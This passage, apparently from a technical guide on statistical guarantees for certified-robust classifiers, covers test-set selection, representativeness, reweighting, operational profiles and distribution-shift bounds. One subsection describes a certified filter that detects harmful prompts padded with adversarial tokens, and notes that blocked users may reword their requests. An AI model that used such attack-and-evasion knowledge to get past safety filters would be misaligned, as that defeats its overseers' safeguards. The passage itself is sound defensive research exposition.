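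Kaulen and colleagues list *CTBENCH* among the works that tune on the test set. Tuning every method equally makes the comparison fair, but the resulting percentages are still unsuitable for a guarantee about the population.

### Choose on one set, certify on another

The camera team can avoid the selection correction by dividing its images into two parts before it starts. It should divide them by video, because information would leak between the parts if both contained frames from the same video. The team uses one part, the selection set, for every choice of classifier, seed, noise level, radius and certifier settings, and can look at it as often as it likes. It then fixes these choices in writing, along with the rule that a timeout counts as uncertified, and certifies the chosen classifier once on the other part.

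Selecting a model on half the images and testing it on the other half can give a better bound than using all the images for both. Suppose the team has 100 candidates, splits its 1,000 independent images evenly, and finds that the winner is correct and certified on 310 of the 500 held-out images. The exact 95% lower bound is 58.3%. If the team instead reused all 1,000 images and the winner was correct and certified on 620, the bound would be 56.8% after the correction for 100 candidates. With Hoeffding's margin and equal certified fractions, an even split is better whenever the number of candidates exceeds 1/δ, which is 20 at δ = 0.05. The held-out bound also remains valid if each candidate depended on earlier selection scores.

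The selection set does not require the slowest certifier. Kaulen and colleagues searched for good settings with fast, incomplete certifiers and used a complete one only for the shortlisted candidates. When they cut the complete certifier's time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the same networks came out best, and the total time for one method fell from 1,311 hours to 208.

The hardest rule to keep is to certify only once. If the team changes the classifier because the held-out result is disappointing, the held-out images become part of the selection set. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that a test set can never again be a true test set, in the strictest sense, once information from it has reached the person building the model.

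A team that expects to need several attempts can set a limit in advance, say five, and have a colleague hold the test images and report only whether the bound reached a target set beforehand. The team stops at the first pass. Until then it hears only "fail", so it cannot use the scores to choose its next design, and the union bound applies with M = 5. The margin for 1,000 images rises from 3.9 to 4.8 points.

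The published result should include the count and the interval as well as the percentage, for example "310 of 500 held-out images, each from a different video, correct and certified at ℓ∞ radius 2/255; one-sided 95% lower bound 58.3%; classifier chosen from 100 candidates on separate images". A reader can then recompute the bound and check that no image was used both to choose the classifier and to certify it.

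## What makes a test set representative

A team can choose its classifier on separate images, certify it once and take every test image from a different video, and its forecast can still be far off because the images show the wrong mix of conditions. Only one in ten of the road camera's test images shows a night scene. If the camera will take half its pictures at night, the expected share of correct and certified images falls from 62% to

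0.5 × (600/900) + 0.5 × (20/100) = 43.3%.

The classifier and its 620 certificates are the same as before.

### Matching a named population

Suppose the images a camera will meet fall into K kinds, such as day and night. Let wₖ be the share of kind k in the deployment population and pₖ the probability that a random image of that kind is correct and certified. The population certified accuracy in deployment is then

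p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K.

The plain certified fraction estimates the same sum but uses the test set's shares vₖ instead of wₖ, so on average it is off by the sum of (vₖ − wₖ)pₖ. For the half-night camera, this error is 0.4 × 0.667 − 0.4 × 0.2, or 18.7 percentage points.

A test set is representative of a deployment population if every relevant kind of image has the same share in both, either because the team drew the images that way or because it reweighted them afterwards. A difference in shares does no harm if the classifier does equally well on all the kinds involved, so the team can probably ignore the day of the week but not darkness. Within each kind, the test images must also be like a random draw from the deployment images. Night pictures of a floodlit junction cannot represent an unlit country road, so a team with both would have to treat them as separate kinds.

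Whether a test set is representative depends on the population it is meant to represent. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) calls representativeness a mutual property of a sample and a population, and says a sample can be representative in one respect but not another. If nothing else differs, the 1,000 road images are representative of the pictures from a camera that takes a tenth of them at night, but not of those from a camera that takes half of them at night.

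A test set can be large, varied or balanced without being representative. A larger test set reduces only the sampling error. With 100,000 images in the same nine-to-one mix, the certified fraction would settle near 62%, and the fraction for the half-night camera would still be about 43%. A varied set, with a few images of every kind of weather, helps the team find weaknesses but gives rare conditions too much influence on the overall percentage. A balanced set has equal numbers of each kind of image (CIFAR-10, for example, has as many frogs as trucks), so it is representative only if those kinds are equally common in deployment. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) notes that developers tend to collect balanced data because they want good performance in every category, especially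 when they do not yet know how people will use the system.

### Six meanings of "representative sample"

In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed how writers used the phrase "representative sample" and found six meanings. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) applies these meanings to machine learning. The table adds what each meaning would involve for the road camera and whether it would justify a forecast.

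| Meaning | What the camera team would do | Does it justify a forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported assertion | Call the images representative without giving a reason | No |
| No selective forces | Pick images at random from everything a deployed camera records | Yes, within the usual sampling margin |
| Miniature of the population | Match the deployment shares of day and night | Yes, if the choice within each kind is random and no relevant kind is missing from the list |
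| Typical cases | Pick images close to the average | No, because unusual images are left out |
| Coverage | Include every condition at least once | Only with enough random images of each condition, and after reweighting |
| Name for a method described later | Explain exactly how it chose the images | Depends on the method |

Unsupported claims that a dataset is representative are still common. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote the documentation of a 2021 dataset sampled from Wikipedia, which calls the dataset "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information". They also describe how researchers long assumed that good results on ImageNet meant good results on other image tasks.

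*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative if the distribution of the population is unknown. This is true of a sample built as a miniature of the population, because the team can only match shares that it knows. But a random sample doesn't require that knowledge, because its guarantee comes from how the team picked the images. If the team labels frames picked at random from a year of recordings, the shares of night, fog and even conditions that nobody thought of will on average match those in the recordings.

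But such a sample requires a camera on the road before the test. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) describes a way around this called shadow mode, in which the system runs in its real setting and engineers record its outputs, but nothing acts on them.

### When a group is missing

Suppose the 1,000 test images included no night images at all. The day images could show that about two thirds of day pictures are correct and certified, but the share at night could be anything from 0% to 100%. For a camera that takes half its pictures at night, the overall share could then lie anywhere between

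0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0 = 33% and 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 1 = 83%.

This range does not account for sampling error. A million more day images would remove almost all of that error but leave the range at 33% to 83%. The team can narrow it only with night images or with an argument about how the classifier behaves at night. Methods that bound the effect of a limited shift do not help, because going from no night images to half night images is a very large shift.

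### Reweighting and its price

If the test set contains every relevant kind of image but in the wrong shares, the team can correct for this by giving each image of kind k the weight wₖ/vₖ. For the half-night camera, the weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a night image and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for a day image. The 600 day successes and 20 night successes then count as 600 × 0.556 + 20 × 5 ≈ 433 out of 1,000, the same 43.3% as before.

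Survey researchers routinely oversample some groups and then correct for it with weights. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard give the example of an American health survey that deliberately oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and young adults, then weighted the answers to match the civilian population. The extra interviews made the results for those groups more precise, and the weights kept the groups from counting too much in the total.

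The camera team has the opposite problem, since half of its estimate now rests on only 100 night images. With Hoeffding's margin for 100 images, 20 successes support a lower bound of only about 8% at 95% confidence. For the reweighted total, Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin

m = √( (ln(1/δ)/2) × (w₁²/n₁ + … + w_K²/n_K) ),

where nₖ is the number of test images of kind k. If the test set already has the deployment shares, the sum in the second bracket is 1/n and the formula reduces to the ordinary margin. Here the sum is 1/360, so the 1,000 images are worth only 360 from the right mix. The margin is 6.5 points and the lower bound is 36.9%. Exact bounds for day and night, each with an error probability of 2.5%, combine to a slightly better 38.1%.

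The formula also shows which additional images would be worth certifying.

| Day images | Night images | Margin for a half-night camera |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 6.5 points |
| 1,300 | 100 | 6.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 6.1 points |
| 500 | 500 | 3.9 points |
| 900 | 500 | 3.4 points |

Adding 400 night images nearly halves the margin, while adding almost a million day images hardly changes it. These margins all assume that the images are independent, so 100 night frames from two videos would give a much less precise estimate.

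Reweighting also lets a team estimate reliability from a test set that it built to find faults. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) compares finding faults to driving practice, where an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and assessing reliability to the driving test. The failure rate in practice would make the driver look worse than they are, but weights could correct for this if the instructor recorded how much more often each manoeuvre came up in practice than on ordinary roads.

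### Operational profiles

Software engineers call the list of weights wₖ an operational profile. They need one because the same program can fail often for one user and rarely for another. Zhao recounts a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

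Zhao and colleagues combine an operational profile with robustness tests to estimate the probability that a classifier gets the next input wrong. They demonstrate the method on a toy problem from Siemens Mobility, in which the inputs are points in a square:

1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that each should contain only one true label. The closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the researchers used cells with sides of 0.004, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
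2. Estimate the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls in cell i, by smoothing the observed points into a continuous density.
3. Assign each cell a true label. A cell with data takes the label of its points, and an empty cell takes the label that the classifier itself predicts most often there. A cell with conflicting labels counts as a complete failure.
4. Test random inputs in each cell and record the failure rate λᵢ.
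5. Weight the failure rates by the profile and add them up: λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ.
6. Combine the uncertainties of all the cells into a variance V for the total, and report λ + 1.96√V as an upper bound at 97.5% confidence.

On the toy problem, the plain average of the cells' failure rates was 0.30% and the weighted total was 0.49%. The weighted total is higher because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the labels, where inputs are frequent.

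The classifier's error on the test set was 1.80%, nearly four times the weighted estimate of 0.4891%, although a random test set from the same profile would estimate the same quantity. Sampling error may explain some of the gap. Another likely cause is the rule for empty cells, which treats the classifier's usual answer as the truth and so cannot detect a region that the classifier gets wrong throughout. The published upper bound of 0.4899% is also suspiciously close to the estimate. It follows from the formula only if the column labeled variance contains standard deviations. If the column does contain variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.

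The number of cells increases exponentially with the number of input values, so the method cannot work directly on images. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues used a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, divided that smaller space into cells, and tested only the most probable ones. They still had to test robustness on the full images. At the reported 0.43 seconds per cell, the 170,000 MNIST cells would take about 20 hours, and at 6.74 seconds per cell, the 23,000 CIFAR-10 cells would take about 43 hours. Weighting the MNIST cells by the profile reduced their average failure rate from 10.7% to 3.7%. Zhao and colleagues give no confidence bound for either dataset.

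A cell's failure rate, unlike a certificate, comes from random inputs. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method and defends using random inputs, on the grounds that every application tolerates some risk and a worst-case test gives only a yes or a no. Random inputs are reasonable for accidental variation such as sensor noise but not for attacks, so the camera team should keep the weights but count each image as a success only if the prediction is correct and certified.

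### Coarser kinds of input

Engineers can keep the number of cells manageable by dividing inputs according to a few nameable conditions. Many already list the conditions in which a system may operate, known as its operational design domain, but without frequencies the list can only be used to check that a test set covers each condition. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines a component's failure probability as a sum over inputs weighted by how often each occurs, and treats a careful description of those frequencies as a key requirement for the domain.

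Herd and colleagues divided driving images by weather and time of day. They tested a detector on 10,000 images from cars and counted how many of the people in the images it found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 22.7% |

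These figures concern ordinary detection, not certificates, but they show how a pooled percentage can hide poor performance on one group. The foggy figure is based on only 22 people, and its exact two-sided 95% interval runs from 8% to 45%, still well below 65%. But the true uncertainty is greater, because people in the same image are not independent.

When Herd and colleagues weighted the results for each situation and added them up, they got the same 65.3%, because they had taken the weights from the same images. Splitting a test set into groups changes the total only if the weights come from somewhere else, such as a log of actual use. The log does not need labels or certificates, so the camera team can get the share of night images from timestamps alone.

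Finer groups describe deployment better but leave fewer images in each group. Herd and colleagues had a single truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. Their estimate of 33% for that situation comes mostly from the starting assumption of 50%.

### When the profile is uncertain

A profile is specific to one use, so one classifier can have several. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two reading tests, one of yes-or-no questions and one of multiple-choice questions from school exams. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the yes-or-no questions and 55.2% of the exam questions correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The table applies three of the paper's profiles to these scores.

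| Share of exam questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

The two models are nearly equal for someone who mostly asks yes-or-no questions, but 26 points apart for someone who mostly asks exam questions. These profiles are illustrative, not measured from real use. Zhao concludes more generally that a public benchmark is only a proxy for use until someone establishes how the two are related, and that more test data do not correct a wrong profile.

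If the team knows only a range for each weight, it can compute the result for the least favourable profile in the range. For example, if the camera will take between 30% and 60% of its pictures at night, the expected share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is between 39% and 53%, before allowing for sampling error. A cautious team would plan with 39%.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, derive such a range from a usage log. If m of the M logged inputs are of a given kind, they put the expected share of that kind between

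m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s),

where s expresses how much weight to give to opinions held before seeing the log. With s = 2 and a log of 20 random frames, 10 of them taken at night, the night share is between 45% and 55%, and the camera's expected certified share is between 41% and 45%. But this range covers only the choice of prior opinion and leaves out the luck of the log itself. An exact 95% interval for 10 out of 20 runs from 27% to 73%, which widens the range for the camera to between 33% and 54%.

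Limited test evidence can cause more uncertainty than not knowing the mix of inputs a system will receive. Tunctürk and colleagues assessed a system of language models that extracts hazard statements for chemicals, and assumed that 20% of inputs would be of the simpler kind. Allowing that share to vary from 5% to 35% widened the range for the system's failure probability from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of the wider range still came from the limited test evidence, which covered only nine substances.

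A team that knows nothing about how often each group will appear in deployment can guarantee only the certified-robust fraction of the worst group, because every input might come from that group. For the road camera, this fraction is 20%, before accounting for sampling error.

### Differences between classes

On standard image benchmarks, the worst group can be far below the average. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) certified 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 from each of the ten classes, in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*. The table shows their results for networks trained with the method Cohen and colleagues introduced.

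| Noise level σ | ℓ2 radius | Certified fraction, all classes | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 60.0% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 42.8% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 23.4% | 2% |

With only 50 images per class, the lowest of the ten class results will be below average by chance alone. If every class had a true rate of 60%, the lowest would typically be about 49%. A result of 32% is much too low for chance to explain, although its 95% interval runs from about 20% to 47%.

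The overall figure of 60% applies to a deployment population with equal numbers of all ten classes. The nine classes other than the worst average 63%. If half of all deployment images belonged to the worst class and the rest were spread evenly, the expected certified-robust share would be about 48%. Correcting for class frequencies is harder than correcting for night images, because it requires labels rather than just timestamps.

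Other work on smoothing also finds differences between classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, certified error is high for cats and dogs and low for cars and ships. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains theoretically how smoothing can make accuracy differ drastically between classes, even if training also uses noise.

Jin and colleagues try to reduce the gap between classes by adding a training penalty based on which classes the network confuses with each other. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.25, the certified-robust fraction of the worst class rose from 32% to 42%, while the overall fraction stayed at 60.0%. With 50 images per class, the worst class gained five images.

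The same differences matter when the groups are people. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) compares groups using the certified radius from smoothing as a measure of how robust a classifier is for each input. A lower average radius for one group may only mean that the proofs are looser for that group. This weakens a claim that the classifier treats the group worse, but it does not affect a forecast of how many images will be correct and certified.

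### A filter for harmful prompts

The same question about populations arises with language models. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies a filter that decides whether a prompt is harmful. The filter deletes tokens (words or pieces of words) from the prompt, runs a safety classifier on the prompt and on each shortened version, and reports the prompt as harmful if the classifier flags any of them. If someone adds no more tokens to a harmful prompt than the filter can delete, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt. So if the classifier flags the original, the filter is certain to flag the altered prompt too.

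The certified detection rate is at least the share of unaltered harmful prompts that the classifier flags. Kumar and colleagues report a rate above 90% using the language model Llama 2 as the classifier on prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of about 500 harmful requests.

The proof works for any harmful prompt that the classifier flags, but the certified percentage depends on which prompts are tested. AdvBench consists of short, direct English requests that researchers put together to test models, not a random sample of the messages people send to a chatbot. Hoeffding's margin for 500 prompts would be 5.5 points, but it would apply only to further prompts from the same source. If half the harmful prompts that reached a deployed filter were in untested languages, a 90% rate on the English prompts could mean an overall rate anywhere from 45% to 95%.

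Collecting a more representative sample takes a lot of labelling. The operator cannot use only the prompts that the filter flagged, because these exclude the harmful ones it missed. It would have to draw prompts at random from all traffic and have people label them. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 labelled prompts would yield about 100 harmful ones. The mix of harmful prompts may also change once the filter is in use, since people whose requests it blocks may reword them.

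The certified rate also leaves out harmless prompts. Each additional version of a prompt that the filter checks adds a chance of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake. How often this happens depends on a second population, the ordinary prompts sent to that service.

### What the EU AI Act asks of test data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training and test data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which it is meant to be used, as far as the purpose requires.

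The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of road traffic, which could cover the road camera. If it does, a provider would find it hard to defend a test set without night images for a camera that works at night. But Article 10 does not specify how closely the test set must match the conditions of use, and it requires neither a confidence bound nor a certified fraction.

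As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to the uses on that list, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so providers can check the consolidated text for the dates in force.

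## When deployment differs from the test population

Reweighting works only for differences the team knows about. Next winter may bring fog, road works or a replacement lens, none of which are represented in the road camera's 1,000 test images, and nobody can list every such change in advance. The team can instead assume a limit on how much the deployment population differs from the test population, and calculate how far the certified-robust fraction could fall below 62%.

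### Bounds from a limit on the difference

Let P be the population of labelled images that the test set came from and Q the deployment population. The total-variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event A:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with nothing in common. "The image is correctly classified and certified" is one such event, so if its probability is p under P and q under Q, then

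q ≥ p − TV(P, Q).

If p is 62% and the distance is at most 0.10, at least 52% of deployment images are correct and certified. In practice the team would subtract 0.10 from its confidence bound of 59.4%, which gives 49.4%. Nobody can improve the formula without more information about the shift, because the share can be exactly 52%. This happens if uncertified images replace certified images that made up a tenth of the population, which is a distance of 0.10.

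For most real shifts the bound is loose. If night images go from 10% to 50% of inputs, and day images and night images do not otherwise change, the shift is 0.40. Two thirds of the day images and a fifth of the night images are correct and certified, so the expected share after the shift is 43%. The bound guarantees only 22%, because it allows for the case where every day image that disappears was correct and certified and no night image replacing it is.

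Another approach is to limit how much more or less common each kind of image can become. Suppose that no kind becomes more than Λ times as common as before, and none falls below λ times its old frequency. The share of failures is then at most Λ(1 − p), and the share of successes is at least λp, so

q ≥ 1 − Λ(1 − p) and q ≥ λp.

These are density-ratio bounds, and the team can use whichever is higher. For the half-night camera, Λ = 5 and λ = 0.56.

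| Share in the test population | Change in deployment | Total-variation bound | Better density-ratio bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | from 10% to 50% night images | 22% | 34.4% |
| 62% | a tenth of images are of an entirely new kind | 52% | 55.8% |
| 99.7% | from 10% to 50% night images | 59.7% | 98.5% |

The limit Λ helps most when failures are rare, because five times a small failure rate is still small. When the certified fraction is 62%, Λ gives no guarantee, since five times the 38% failure rate is more than 100%, so the 34.4% comes from λ.

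Neither method gives a useful guarantee when the populations do not overlap. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022) point out that the total-variation distance is then 1, however similar the inputs look. A replacement lens that tints every picture very slightly could have this effect. If none of the new pictures could have come from the old lens, the bound on q is zero.

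### The shift that a certificate already covers

Perturbation certificates work well for small changes such as a faint tint. If every image changes by at most ε and keeps its true label, accuracy is still at least p, whether an attacker or a lens caused the change. But if the lens has already changed an image by s, a certificate of radius ε around the original covers further changes only up to ε − s.

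The certificate covers no other kind of shift. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that moving most images sideways by one pixel is a large change in any of the usual distances, though it looks subtle to a person. They also tested a leading MNIST defence, a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, by drawing a line at a random angle across a digit. They needed a median of six attempts to cause an error. The network had no certificates, but certificates at radius 0.3 would not have covered these images, because a white line on a black background changes pixels by far more than 0.3.

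Researchers can certify robustness to other transformations, but each kind needs its own proof. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a certifier for changes such as shear, which slants an image. In a test on 100 correctly classified images with a 20-minute limit, the certifier succeeded on 76 for shear of up to 0.1, but on only four for shear of up to 0.2.

### Limiting the average move

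The Wasserstein distance between two populations is the smallest average distance that the inputs of one must move to turn it into the other. If the populations differ only by a faint tint, this distance is small, even though the total-variation distance may be 1. It can also be small when a few images move a long way, as long as the others barely move.

Ordinary certificates already give a bound of this kind. If the average move is a, then by Markov's inequality at most a share a/r of the images can move by r or more. The others keep their correct prediction if they have a certificate of radius r. If p(r) is the population certified accuracy at that radius and the labels do not change, then

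accuracy on Q ≥ p(r) − a/r.

With 49% certified at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, and an average move of 0.1, the guaranteed accuracy is 29%.

Kumar and colleagues lose less by using a different model. It adds random noise to each input once, classifies the noisy copy and returns that answer without taking a vote. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and an average Euclidean move of at most a, they prove that

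|expected accuracy on P − expected accuracy on Q| ≤ 2Φ(a/(2σ)) − 1.

When an image moves by a distance s, the Gaussian distributions of its noisy copies before and after the move have total-variation distance 2Φ(s/(2σ)) − 1. The chance of a correct answer cannot change by more than that. This bound rises more and more slowly as s grows, so for a given average distance a, the average bound is largest when every image moves equally far. Using a in place of s therefore gives a valid bound for the whole population.

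With σ = 0.5 and an average move of 0.1, accuracy falls by at most about 8 percentage points, so a randomized model that is right 75% of the time on the test population would still be right at least 67% of the time. But 0.1 is a very small move. Changing every value of a 32-by-32 colour image by just one brightness step is a move of 0.22, which could lower accuracy by up to 17 points. The maximum drop is 38 points for an average move of 0.5 and 68 points for 1.0.

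This guarantee covers the expected accuracy of a randomized model, which may give different answers for the same image. It does not bound the certified fraction or certify any single image. It needs little computation. Kumar and colleagues estimated the accuracy from 100,000 samples on CIFAR-10, with a Clopper–Pearson bound at 99.9% confidence, in about 25 seconds. Cohen and colleagues needed longer than that to certify a single ImageNet picture.

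The method also works with distances that suit natural changes better than pixel differences do. For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues measure distance by the number of times the red, green and blue intensities are doubled or halved. A strong tint is then a small distance, although it changes almost every pixel value. One version of their model keeps a single, randomly chosen colour channel and has a guaranteed accuracy of 87.1% under colour shifts of any size. But each such distance requires a formula for the transformation. They have no formula for weather and leave it to future work, so the guarantee does not cover a road camera in fog.

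Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, had earlier bounded the average loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise, over every population within a Wasserstein distance ρ. They let an imaginary attacker move each input z₀ to any z, at a price of γ per unit of the moving cost c(z, z₀), which is typically the squared distance. For any γ ≥ 0,

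worst-case average loss ≤ γρ + average over P of max over z of [loss(z) − γ·c(z, z₀)].

If the loss is a smooth function of the input and γ is large enough, the function being maximized inside the formula has a single peak, which a computer can find efficiently. A large γ, meaning a high penalty for moving inputs, corresponds to a small ρ, so the method suits small to moderate shifts. Finding the maximum is NP-hard for the most common networks, because their units have a sharp corner at zero, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units.

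*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a second budget. The Wasserstein budget covers the shift, and a budget γ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of difference, covers the sampling error in the training set. The guarantee holds with high probability only if γ is larger than m·ln(4/δ)/n, where n is the number of training images and m is the number of balls of a small radius δ needed to cover all possible inputs.

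Even a low estimate of m would leave the guarantee close to worthless, although Liu and colleagues argue that m is manageable because real images vary in few independent directions. Suppose m is 400,000, the low end of the rough estimate for a single MNIST digit at a radius of 0.1. With 60,000 training images and δ = 0.1, γ would have to exceed 24, and a budget that large allows a population in which all but one image in a billion are new. The method can still improve training, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

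### Where the size of the shift comes from

A weakness of all these bounds is that someone must supply the size of the shift. The team can measure some shifts from a log, such as a change in the share of pictures taken at night. Measuring the distance between whole populations of images is much harder. Two finite samples of photographs usually have no picture in common, so comparing them directly would give a total-variation distance of 1 even if both came from the same population.

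The Wasserstein distance has a similar problem. A held-out CIFAR-10 image typically lies a Euclidean distance of about 10 from its nearest training image. Two samples from the same population would therefore appear to be about 10 apart, which is a hundred times the average move of 0.1 for which the loss was at most 8 points.

A team that can label a random sample of deployment images doesn't need to estimate the shift, because it can run the certification on those images and count how many are correct and certified. Without such a sample, the formulas are more useful for finding the largest shift that would still meet a requirement. If the camera's operator requires at least half of all images to be correct and certified, the confidence bound of 59.4% allows a total-variation shift of up to 0.094. The team can then consider whether a shift that large is plausible.

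The kind of change also matters. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that may decline to answer and guarantees a minimum precision, the share of their answers that are right. Its formal guarantees cover only the population that supplied the certification data. On CLINC, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, precision fell to 75.3% when the share of requests outside the assistant's scope rose to 30%. Reweighting with the exact new frequencies restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

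Reweighting by input frequencies cannot help if the right answers change while the inputs stay the same. For the road camera, this would happen if a new rule counted electric scooters as cyclists instead of pedestrians. In the experiments in *Available Guardrails*, a change of this kind affecting 5% of cases cut the system's coverage by about half, even with fresh labels. At 10%, the system stopped answering altogether. The total-variation bound does cover such changes, because it applies to events that include the label, but detecting them would take more than a log of unlabelled images.

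### Certificates on corrupted images

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) measured the losses in practice in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*. They took networks trained for randomized smoothing on clean images and certified them on corrupted copies of the test images. CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test set, has 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, and ImageNet has a similar set. They report the average certified radius, counting a wrong prediction as zero, which equals the area under the curve of the certified fraction against the radius.

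They grouped the corruptions by spatial frequency. High-frequency corruptions, such as random noise, change abruptly from one pixel to the next. Low-frequency corruptions, such as fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast, change large areas together. The table shows the results for the standard training method, with the loss relative to clean images in brackets.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | ImageNet, σ = 0.5 |
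|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| High-frequency corruptions | 0.435 (−6%) | 0.385 (−36%) |
| Mid-frequency corruptions | 0.353 (−23%) | 0.228 (−62%) |
| Low-frequency corruptions | 0.301 (−35%) | 0.155 (−74%) |

At the highest severity, low-frequency corruptions more than halved the average certified radius on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues trace this to the Gaussian noise used in training. That noise is equally strong at all frequencies, while natural photographs vary mostly at low frequencies. Relative to the photograph, the noise is therefore strongest at high frequencies, so the network learns to ignore high-frequency corruptions such as fine grain but not low-frequency ones such as haze.

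They reject the explanation that foggy images are simply too hard, because other networks, built to be robust in practice but without certificates, remained accurate on the same corruptions at every severity. Some loss of certified radius may still be unavoidable. If fog halves the contrast of every image, it also halves the Euclidean distance between any two of them, which leaves less room for certified balls.

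Different training recovers part of the loss. Sun and colleagues altered training images at all frequencies and penalised the network for inconsistent predictions. On CIFAR-10, the average certified radius on low-frequency corruptions such as fog rose from 0.301 to 0.384. The radius on clean images also rose, to 0.535, so the radius on those corruptions was still 28% smaller than on clean images.

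A certificate for a foggy image is as valid as one for a clear image, so the paper's conclusion that weather can make the guarantees of smoothing "useless" is too strong for individual certificates. But a team that certified only clear images would greatly overestimate how many certificates it will get in fog and how large their radii will be.

### Unseen styles, hospitals and locations

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, found much smaller losses. They trained on three of the four styles in PACS, a dataset that shows the same kinds of objects in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and certified the smoothed network on the fourth. For pixel changes, the average certified radius was about 6% lower on the held-out style.

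In a medical test, they trained on tissue images from four hospitals and certified on images from a fifth, and certified accuracy dropped four times as much as on PACS. They also found that visual similarity did not predict the loss. Photographs were the style least like the others by a standard measure. Yet for certificates against shifting the image, a network trained on the other three styles had a larger average certified radius on photographs than on the styles it was trained on.

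Their attack experiments include a case closer to the road camera: TerraIncognita, a set of pictures from wildlife cameras at several locations. A network trained to resist attacks of up to 2/255 stayed correct under attack on 52.9% of images from the locations it was trained on, but on only 4.0% from an unseen location. A sound certifier could therefore have certified at most 4.0% of the images from the unseen location at that radius.

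Mao and colleagues tested networks trained for certification on MNIST-C, which applies 15 corruptions to handwritten digits. They measured ordinary accuracy relative to accuracy on clean digits, and did not certify the corrupted images. Training for certification considerably helped or harmed accuracy, depending on the corruption. Both it and training against attacks failed on images with changed brightness. The networks with the highest certified fractions on clean digits were not consistently the best on corrupted ones.

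Differences in design help explain why these studies disagree. Alhamoud and colleagues started with networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs, then trained them on randomly altered images in three styles. Sun and colleagues trained their standard networks on clean images of one kind with added noise. The shifts also differ, since sketches have strong outlines and fog weakens outlines.

The measurements also differ. Sun and colleagues count a misclassified image as having a radius of zero. Alhamoud and colleagues describe their average radius as an average over correctly classified samples. If it excludes misclassified samples, it does not reflect any loss of accuracy. Their certified-accuracy curves also use the best noise level for each radius, so they combine results from several classifiers. Mao and colleagues' results concern only accuracy, so they cannot settle the question.

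The camera team can't subtract any of these losses from its own 62%, because the loss varies with the type of shift. In the same paper, it was 6% between painting styles and almost total between camera locations. The team has to certify images from the conditions it expects.

### Test sets collected a second time

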